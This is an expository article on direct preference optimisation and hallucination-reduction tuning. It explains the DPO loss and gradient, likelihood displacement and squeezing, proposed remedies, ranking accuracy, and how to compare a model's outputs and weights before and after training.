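# Direct preference optimisation and hallucination-reduction tuning: effects on a model's outputs and on its weights

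## What DPO trains, and where its effects can be measured

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one answer to be better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now use it for many purposes, including making models hallucinate less, which roughly means stating fewer falsehoods.

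DPO does this by changing the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Researchers can therefore look for the effects of a DPO run in the model's answers, in its weights, or in the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The same run often looks different depending on which of these they examine.

### From logits to the probability of an answer

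A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program running the model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

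DPO compares whole answers, so it needs the probability of a whole answer. That is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, as in Xiao and Zhu (2026), *Foundations of Large Language Models*:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here π is the model, x the prompt and y an answer of n tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is 0.1 and its log-probability is about −2.3. Long answers have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, an answer of a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.00003. This makes the raw figure hard to interpret, so the change from a baseline is more useful.

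DPO usually follows a stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given answers by raising their log-probability. SFT includes no examples of what to avoid. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should have information about the misconception, but it should not repeat it in half of its answers. A comparison between two answers can express that requirement directly.

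### The DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). Training begins with two copies of one model, normally the SFT model. One copy stays frozen throughout and serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The other, $\pi_\theta$, has weights θ that change during training. The log-probability that an answer y has gained since training began is

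$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where a fall counts as a negative gain. Training adjusts θ so as to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The formula first subtracts the rejected answer's gain from the chosen answer's gain, then multiplies the difference by a positive constant, β, to give the reward margin. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the margin to a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs.

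Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen answer's log-probability rises from −40 to −38, and the rejected answer's falls from −42 to −45. The gains are 2 and −3, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss for this pair is about 0.47. Before training, the two copies of the model agreed, so the margin was zero and the loss was log 2, or about 0.69. The loss would also be 0.47 if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected answer's by 7, since, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out, only the difference between the gains counts. Researchers call such a fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement".

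In RLHF, unlike in DPO, developers first train a separate reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a numerical score r(x, y). They fit the scores to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ of the difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise the score of its answers minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence, defined below, measures how far apart two output distributions are.

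Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the scores need no model of their own. The best possible solution to the RLHF problem has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

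The term with Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. It cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Replacing the ideal model with the model under training in this difference gives the reward margin in the DPO loss. DPO therefore computes rewards from the language model's own probabilities relative to the reference model's, instead of using a separate reward model.

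DPO needs only two models in memory at once, compared with four for classic RLHF, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The survey also reports that DPO copes worse with errors in the preference pairs and with prompts unlike those in training, because it has no separate reward model to smooth out noisy labels.

### Outputs, activations and weights

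One can treat a model's weights as one long list of numbers, about half a billion of them in the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each possible list is a point in weight space. Training moves the model from one point to another, and the weight update is the difference between the two. Researchers usually measure the update's size as an ordinary distance (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and divide it by the same quantity for the starting weights.

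Activations are the internal numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. Most language models are Transformers, which are built as a stack of layers, and each layer passes one vector per token to the next. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers, and each vector holds 896 numbers. Changing the prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

Output space covers the model's probabilities for next tokens and whole answers, and the text sampled from them.

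A model computes its outputs from its weights and its input, and DPO changes only the weights. So if the answers to a fixed prompt change after DPO by more than random sampling explains, the cause must be somewhere in the weights. The question is which measurement can detect it.

For outputs, the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same vocabulary,

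$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where v runs over the tokens. Suppose a model gave two possible next tokens 50% each before training and gives them 90% and 10% afterwards. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.37 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). In the other direction it is 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, though it is zero only when the distributions are identical. To compare two models, researchers run both over the same text and average the divergence over all positions. The answer then holds for that kind of text, and two models that agree closely on encyclopaedia articles might still differ on medical questions.

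### Distance in weights is not distance in behaviour

A large weight update need not cause a large change in behaviour. For example, a network might have two layers with one weight each, 0.3 and then 4, and a ReLU between them (a function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero). An input of 2 gives 0.6 after the first layer and 2.4 at the output. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 changes them to 3 and 0.4. The same input then gives 6 after the first layer, but the output is still 2.4.

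The output is unchanged for every other input too, because scaling ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. But the weights have moved from (0.3, 4) to (3, 0.4), a distance of 4.5, which is more than the length of the original weight vector. The activation between the two weights has also grown tenfold, so a large change in activations need not change the output either. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the same rescaling works for whole weight matrices and any positive factor. It doesn't affect the KL divergence between outputs, because the outputs stay the same.

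Transformer weights can also be rescaled without changing the model's outputs. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) doubles the query matrix of an attention layer and halves the key matrix. The model uses only the product of the two, so its predictions stay the same. The same kind of rescaling works on the value and output matrices and on part of the SwiGLU block in newer models, but it fails in layers that use GELU, a smoother variant of ReLU. There is little reason to expect a DPO run to produce a tenfold rescaling on its own, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) found that the paired matrices in eight public checkpoints were already close to balance (factors between 0.84 and 1.08 would even them out). The example proves that weight distance can be large when the outputs are unchanged, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

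The opposite failure has occurred in a real model, where updates of the same size had very different effects on accuracy. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, started from the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which solves 59.5% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test. The released chat model, which is the base model plus the developers' post-training update, solves 64.5% (with a different prompt format). When Altaf instead added random updates to the base model, matched to the real update in size matrix by matrix, accuracy fell to between 4% and 6%.

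In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how much the direction of a weight update matters. For a range of released models, he computed the KL divergence that a small step along each training update causes, and divided it by the figure for a random step of the same size. This ratio was about 1 for long stretches of pretraining, about 5 for SFT, and between roughly 400 and 23,000 for DPO, although the DPO stages had moved the weights by only a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of their norm.

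We can't attribute all of that gap to preference training itself, because in most of Shiromani's controlled runs the ratio fell as training moved the weights further, and the released SFT stages had moved them much further than the DPO stages had. When he compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B after each had moved the weights the same distance, DPO's ratio was only two to four times as high as SFT's, but a tiny weight update is still clearly not evidence of a tiny effect.

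### LoRA adapters

Training every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers train a LoRA adapter instead. The method, from *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a constant that sets the scale. For an 896 by 896 matrix and r = 8, the adapter has 14,336 trainable numbers instead of 802,816. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. In the usual set-up, described in *BaLoRA* (2026), B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first and a DPO run begins exactly at its reference model. After training, developers can add the scaled product BA to $W_0$ and use the result as an ordinary model.

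LoRA complicates the study of weight updates in two ways. First, the update BA has rank at most r, so its low rank reflects the developer's choice of r and should not be reported as a finding about DPO. Second, different pairs of B and A can produce the same update. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged, so comparisons between runs should use the product rather than the separate factors.

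### Aiming a preference pair at hallucination

A hallucination is a statement in the model's answer that is false or unsupported by the source or image it should be based on. Abstention means declining to answer or answering "I don't know".

To train against hallucination, a developer uses pairs of answers that differ in factual accuracy. For the prompt "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?", the chosen answer could be "She won it in 1911" and the rejected answer "She won it in 1908". The words before the year are the same in both, so their contributions to the reward margin cancel, and the loss acts on the year. The formula doesn't refer to truth, so if the labels were swapped, the same procedure would train the model towards 1908. Developers hope that many such pairs, labelled by people or automatic checks, will teach the model something more general than the individual facts.

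If the chosen answer were "I don't know", the pair would train the model to abstain. That can also lower the number of false statements, but only because the model answers fewer questions, and it may withhold correct answers along with wrong ones.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers have looked for the effects of DPO in six ways, and much confusion comes from using one kind of evidence to answer a question that needs another. For example, a difference between two released checkpoints combines the effect of the preferences with the effect of training for longer. To separate the two, Altaf used a swapped-label control, running DPO on the same pairs but exchanging the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of them, so that there was no net preference to learn.

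| Evidence | Question it addresses | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory of the loss | What does a lower loss guarantee about the model's probabilities? | What a real, finite training run does |
| Output comparison | How do probabilities and text differ before and after training? | Where inside the model the difference arises |
| Checkpoint comparison | How far did the weights move, and how many of them changed? | What caused the movement, and whether it affects behaviour |
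| Controlled training | Which features of the update depend on the preferences themselves? | Whether the result carries over to larger models and other recipes |
| Intervention on neurons or activations | Does altering this part of the model alter the behaviour? | Whether other parts could produce the same behaviour |
| Hallucination trials | Does the trained model make fewer false or unsupported statements? | Whether it became more accurate or only more cautious, unless the trial scores both |

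## What the DPO loss determines and what it leaves open

The DPO loss depends on the model only through the reward margin. Lowering the loss on a pair widens the gap between the chosen answer's gain and the rejected answer's, but it doesn't fix either gain separately. In many DPO runs, both answers become less likely.

### The gradient

Training lowers the loss in steps. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction.

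For a single preference pair, let m be the reward margin, so that the loss is −log σ(m). The derivative of this with respect to m is −σ(−m). In the gradient of the margin itself, the reference model's terms drop out, because that model is frozen:

$$\nabla_\theta m = \beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Multiplying the two derivatives gives the gradient of the loss, which Mouiche and Bahi (2026) write in the same form in *Gradient-Gated DPO*:

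$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient combines a push to raise the chosen answer's log-probability with an equally weighted push to lower the rejected answer's. The factor σ(−m) scales both. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. It is 0.8 when a pair's margin is −1.4 and 0.2 when it is 1.4, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model separates worst. The factor becomes very small for large margins but never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers the loss a little further.

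### A wider margin with a less likely answer

Suppose β is 0.1, and during training the chosen answer's log-probability goes from −40 to −44 while the rejected answer's goes from −42 to −60. The changes are −4 and −18, so the margin is 0.1 × (−4 + 18) = 1.4. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.220, even though the chosen answer has become about 55 times less likely (e⁴ ≈ 55).

The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen from −40 to −33 and the rejected answer's had fallen from −42 to −49, which would make the chosen answer about 1,100 times more likely than before. A developer who watches only the loss and the reward margin can't tell these two runs apart. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a weakness of margin-based losses in general, because they specify the desired behaviour only through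 the difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

It may seem odd that the chosen answer can fall at all when the gradient contains a push that raises it. The reason is that both pushes act on the same weights. Write a for the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and b for the gradient of the rejected answer's. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, worked out what one small step does to each answer. In terms of log-probabilities, their result is

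$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx c\,(\|a\|^2 - a \cdot b), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx c\,(a \cdot b - \|b\|^2)$$

where c is a positive number (the step size times βσ(−m)). The chosen answer falls whenever a · b is larger than ‖a‖².

A DPO step can widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers while making both answers less likely. For example, in a model with two weights, let the gradients of these log-probabilities be a = (1, 0) for the chosen answer and b = (2, 1) for the rejected one, and let the step change the weights by c(a − b), with c = 0.01. To first order, the ca term raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 0.01, but the −cb term lowers it by 0.02, so it falls by 0.01. The rejected answer's log-probability falls by 0.03, so the gap grows by 0.02.

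The gap between the two log-probabilities can't shrink. Jian and colleagues also state this about the raw probabilities, but it isn't true of them in general. If the chosen answer in the example started at 0.5 and the rejected one at 0.01, the step would lower the first by about 0.005 and the second by only 0.0003, so the gap would shrink.

The formula was checked against a DPO run on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The log-probability of the chosen answers rose slowly at first and then declined, and the bracket in the first expression went from positive to negative, as the formula predicts. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell throughout.

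The two gradients often overlap in real preference data. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, computed a · b for test pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, on an SFT version of Llama 3-8B, and found it was positive for 71.4% of them. For these pairs, pushing down the rejected answer's probability also pulls down the chosen answer's, though the chosen answer's probability falls overall only if a · b exceeds ‖a‖². Some of the pairs are near-duplicates. In one, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one adds only that he is the protagonist.

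Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer a different diagnosis in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers instead of the weights, and find a larger derivative for the less likely answer. If the chosen answer has a probability of 1% and the rejected one 0.1%, the rejected answer's derivative is ten times as large. This imbalance probably explains little on its own, because it comes from the choice of units. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are equal and opposite. Their derivation also assumes that the gradients of different answers' scores are almost at right angles, which is hard to reconcile with the overlap that Yang and colleagues measured.

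### Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities sum to 1, so if the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call the displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

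They showed that the catastrophic kind can occur in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to output one token indicating whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one preference pair. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest (an average over ten runs with different prompts), and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained.

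Their explanation starts from a token's logit, which is the inner product of the token's own vector and the hidden vector that the last layer produces for the current position. When the chosen and rejected responses are one token each, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so the subtraction removes most of what they share. A later section examines the related claim that DPO amounts to adding one steering vector to the activations.

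Suppose each token's vector has two coordinates, one for negative meaning and one for how usual the word is as a short reply, with (2, 1) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 2) for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2), because the coordinates for negative meaning cancel. Moving the hidden vector a little way in this direction changes the logits in proportion to 2 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 4 for "Yes". "Yes" therefore becomes more likely relative to "No" at every step. If these are the only three tokens, the probability of "No" falls once "Yes" is more than twice as likely as "Never".

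For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). The score is $S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2$, where $S_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors along the chosen answer and $S_l$ is the sum along the rejected answer. This is the same comparison as in Jian and colleagues' formula, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues tested the score by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict the effect.

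Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often, but refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The models had written the candidate answers themselves, and for over 70% of the prompts both answers in the pair were refusals. DPO lowered the probability of both refusals, including the preferred one, and raised the probability of answers that complied. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusal rates.

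### Squeezing

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a second mechanism, the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax function and is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely.

Consider one position in a text and a push against one token alone. The gradient lowers the rejected token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. With a step size of 1, four tokens would change as follows:

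| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability was only 0.01 before the step, so nearly all of the 0.10 that token A gained came from B and C. Even if B were the better answer, this step would have made it less likely.

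A DPO step also pushes the model towards the chosen answer. At the first token where the two answers differ, the preceding text is identical, so the terms that depend on the current probabilities cancel, and the direct effect is to move only the two competing logits. After that token, the model conditions on different text in each answer, and the terms no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland therefore say that squeezing is more complicated in a real model than in the simple case.

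Their experiments nevertheless fit the account. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of answer, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these became less likely during DPO. To find out where the probability went, they added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. This sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data), whereas SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers only from −130 to −90. The rise shows that the model's distributions became much more peaked, although the model would not necessarily write this sequence of tokens, because each one is predicted from the chosen answer's words.

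Jian and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller test. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, then ran DPO with five correct answers as the preferred set and five wrong ones as the rejected set, leaving out the model's most likely answer. Both the correct answers and the omitted answer became more likely. If a model's most likely answer is wrong and isn't in the rejected set, DPO can make it even more likely.

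Ren and Sutherland's account of hallucination mostly concerns SFT. In their SFT runs, training on the answer to one question also made that answer more likely as a reply to other questions, so a model might answer question A with facts from question B. They call this a hypothetical explanation for specific types of hallucination. For DPO, they suggest that squeezing could make a model repeat phrases.

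Displacement might still undermine a factual pair. In the earlier example about Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, suppose the probability of "1911" fell from 0.30 to 0.20 and that of "1908" from 0.20 to 0.02. The loss would go down, but the model would give some other response 78% of the time instead of 50%. The loss would be the same whether the added probability went to "I don't know", which could reduce the number of false statements, or to "1903", the year of her first prize, which would increase it.

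### Remedies

Most proposed remedies weaken the push against the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected answer's gain by a constant slightly below 1. They prove that, when the gradients overlap, this raises the chosen answer's probability compared with DPO, though typically with a smaller margin. With the constant at 0.95, the model's perplexity on chosen test answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability per token, so the average token of a chosen answer was about four times less likely under DPO.

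The effect on answer quality was much smaller, so a higher probability for the chosen answers doesn't guarantee better answers. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4o graded the answers, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO. Only three of the ten settings of the constant beat that, the best scoring 6.74, and the 0.95 setting scored 6.44. For Qwen 2-7B, none of the ten beat DPO, though a version that raised the constant gradually from 0.95 to 1 scored 7.04 against DPO's 6.88.

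Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, reduces the rejected answer's gain when the model already assigns that answer a low probability. The main version multiplies the gain by a factor close to 1 when the average token has a probability of 0.2, by 0.5 when the probability is 0.1, and by about 0.02 when it is 0.02. The rationale is that making an already unlikely answer even less likely achieves little except squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) points to the same problem in models that process images, where rejected answers that the model already separates easily still contribute a large, noisy gradient.

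Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two of them, IPO and Cal-DPO, train towards a fixed target instead of widening the margin without limit. The figures are changes in log-probability from the SFT model, and the margin is the chosen response's change minus the rejected response's, not multiplied by β.

| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
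| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO (main version) | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The two methods with the largest margins also caused some of the worst falls in the probability of the chosen answers, so the margin is a poor guide to whether a run is going well. The table also casts doubt on two earlier remedies. DPO-Shift made little difference here, though Yang and colleagues had tested it on much larger models and for one epoch instead of five or six. The other remedy, proposed by Ren and Sutherland, is to train on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO. In their experiments, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to one trained the ordinary way 69% of the time after four epochs of DPO,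 and Claude did so 60% of the time. But on Pythia-410M, the probability of the chosen answers fell as far as it did under plain DPO.

Other proposals change the optimisation. Jian and colleagues combine SFT and DPO in one procedure and add a penalty whenever the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the chosen answer's. They do this because, by their formula, a small step is certain to raise the chosen answer's probability if its gradient is the longer one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to rapid growth of the prediction error along directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes a training method that penalises such curvature.

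Removing the push against rejected answers altogether would probably be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO loss and finds that the rejected half has no clear benefit on data like the training set, but helps shape behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training. This may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

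### A falling loss and a wrong ranking

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO often fails to teach a model to give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They distinguish between two measures that are easy to confuse. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin, which means that the chosen answer's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's since training began. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is the more likely of the two.

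Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40. With β at 0.1, the margin m must exceed 1 before the chosen answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. At a margin of 0.9, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.34 and the pair counts as correct under reward accuracy, but the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. The gradient on this pair has also weakened, because its scaling factor σ(−m) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.29.

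Even perfect training can leave the ranking wrong. If a share α of people prefer the chosen answer, and their preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, Chen and colleagues show that the ideal DPO solution satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the example, the reference model makes the rejected answer about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one. If 60% of people prefer the chosen answer, the last factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which is far too small to reverse the order. If 75% prefer it, the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is large enough to make the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one.

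Real models fall well short of this ideal. On the validation pairs of AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% correctly, while the ideal solution would have ranked about 99% (the median over a range of values for β). Length explains part of the shortfall, because longer answers have lower probabilities and people often prefer longer answers. But adjusting for length raised the figure only to 54%, compared with 98% for the ideal solution. Chen and colleagues report that DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking and that the reference model's probabilities largely determine which pairs end up in the right order.

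A DPO-trained model can still be useful if its ranking accuracy is low, because in use it generates its own text and never has to choose between the two answers in a pair. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that it rises with the win rate (how often judges prefer the model's answers to a baseline's) while the model is close to its reference, but that the two move in opposite directions further away.

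### From weight updates to output changes

The results so far concern probabilities. To connect them to the size of a weight update, one can ask how far a small update δ moves the model's output distribution. The answer to a good approximation is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[s\,s^{\top}\big]$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, the vector s is the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the weights, and the average is over prompts and over answers sampled from the model. The formula comes from expanding log π in powers of δ. The first-order term averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1 before and after the update, so the leading term is quadratic.

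F assigns each direction in weight space a value, which is large if moving the weights that way changes the outputs a lot. Suppose the value is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An update of length 0.1 gives a KL divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 in the first direction and ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005 in the second, which is ten thousand times smaller. A DPO run can therefore move the weights very little and still have a large effect, as in Shiromani's measurements. The value is zero in directions that rescale the weights without changing the outputs.

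The approximation holds only for small updates. In the earlier example, two tokens go from 50% each to 90% and 10%. If the model's only weight is the difference between their logits, the Fisher value is 0.25 and the weight moves by 2.2, so the formula gives 0.60. The true divergence is 0.51 in this direction and 0.37 in the other. F also depends on which prompts are included in the average, so an update could have a small effect on ordinary chat and a large one on medical questions.

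The theories of displacement rest on simplifications too. The formula of Jian and colleagues describes one small step, but a DPO run takes many, and in their own experiment the probability of the chosen answers changed direction partway through. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one training example on others stays fairly stable during training. Razin and colleagues treat each hidden vector as freely adjustable, although in a real network the same weights produce all of them. Their CHES score still predicted which pairs would cause displacement in real models. But they say that for answers of ordinary length it is hard to predict which kinds of answer will gain probability. This matters more for hallucination than whether the chosen answer loses probability, so researchers have to measure it on the trained model.

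## Comparing a model's outputs before and after training

To see which answers gained probability in a DPO run, researchers compare the trained model with its reference model. They can feed both models the same text and compare next-token probabilities at each position, or have each model write its own answers and compare those. The two comparisons can disagree, and some common summaries of them hide changes that matter for hallucination.

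### Fixed text and free sampling

The position-by-position comparison can use any text, such as a web page, a reference answer, or an answer that one of the models generated earlier. At each position, the researcher gives both models the same preceding tokens and either computes the KL divergence between their predictions or checks whether they have the same most likely token. Neither model generates tokens during the comparison, so the result for a given text has no sampling noise.

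If the trained model wrote the text, the divergences add up to something useful. Their sum, averaged over many sampled answers, is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

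Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position t. If the sum is computed on a web page instead of a sampled answer, it measures only how differently the models predict that page.

Freely sampled answers can differ a lot even when the two models' distributions are close at every position. Suppose that, even with their random choices matched as closely as possible, the models produce different tokens 2% of the time at each position. Over 100 tokens, the chance that their texts differ is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. After the first difference, each model continues from a different text. A different adverb may not matter, but a "Yes" in place of a "No" changes the answer.

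The two models can also diverge widely on a fixed text without the difference showing up in their own answers, because the text may contain sentences that neither model would write. A token's probability might also rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which makes it a hundred times more likely but still leaves it missing from almost every sample.

Sampled answers can reveal changes that don't show up in any single token, but researchers have to decide what to measure. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave three open models 11 different personas through DPO followed by SFT. They told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it in its answer without naming it. Another language model then guessed the choice from the answer, so the results depend partly on that judge. They repeated this for 25,000 answers and ranked about 150 traits by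 how often the model picked them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after it.

### Greedy and sampled decoding

The rule for picking tokens also affects the result of a comparison. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Sampling at a temperature below 1 falls between the two, because dividing the logits by the temperature before applying the softmax shifts probability towards the likelier tokens.

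The table shows two possible effects of training at a position where one token makes the answer correct and the only alternative makes it wrong.

| Probability of the correct token | KL divergence (new from old) | Greedy errors | Sampled errors | Sampled errors at temperature 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 → 0.75 | 0.086 | 0% → 0% | 45% → 25% | 43% → 17% |
| 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.0008 | 100% → 0% | 51% → 49% | 51% → 49% |

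In the first row, training removes almost half of the sampled errors, but greedy decoding gives the same correct answer before and after. In the second row, the probabilities barely change, but greedy decoding goes from always wrong to always right. A test that uses only greedy decoding detects a change only on questions where the correct token becomes, or stops being, the most probable one. It can therefore miss a broad improvement, or show a large gain from a slight one if the correct token and its strongest rival have nearly equal probabilities on many questions.

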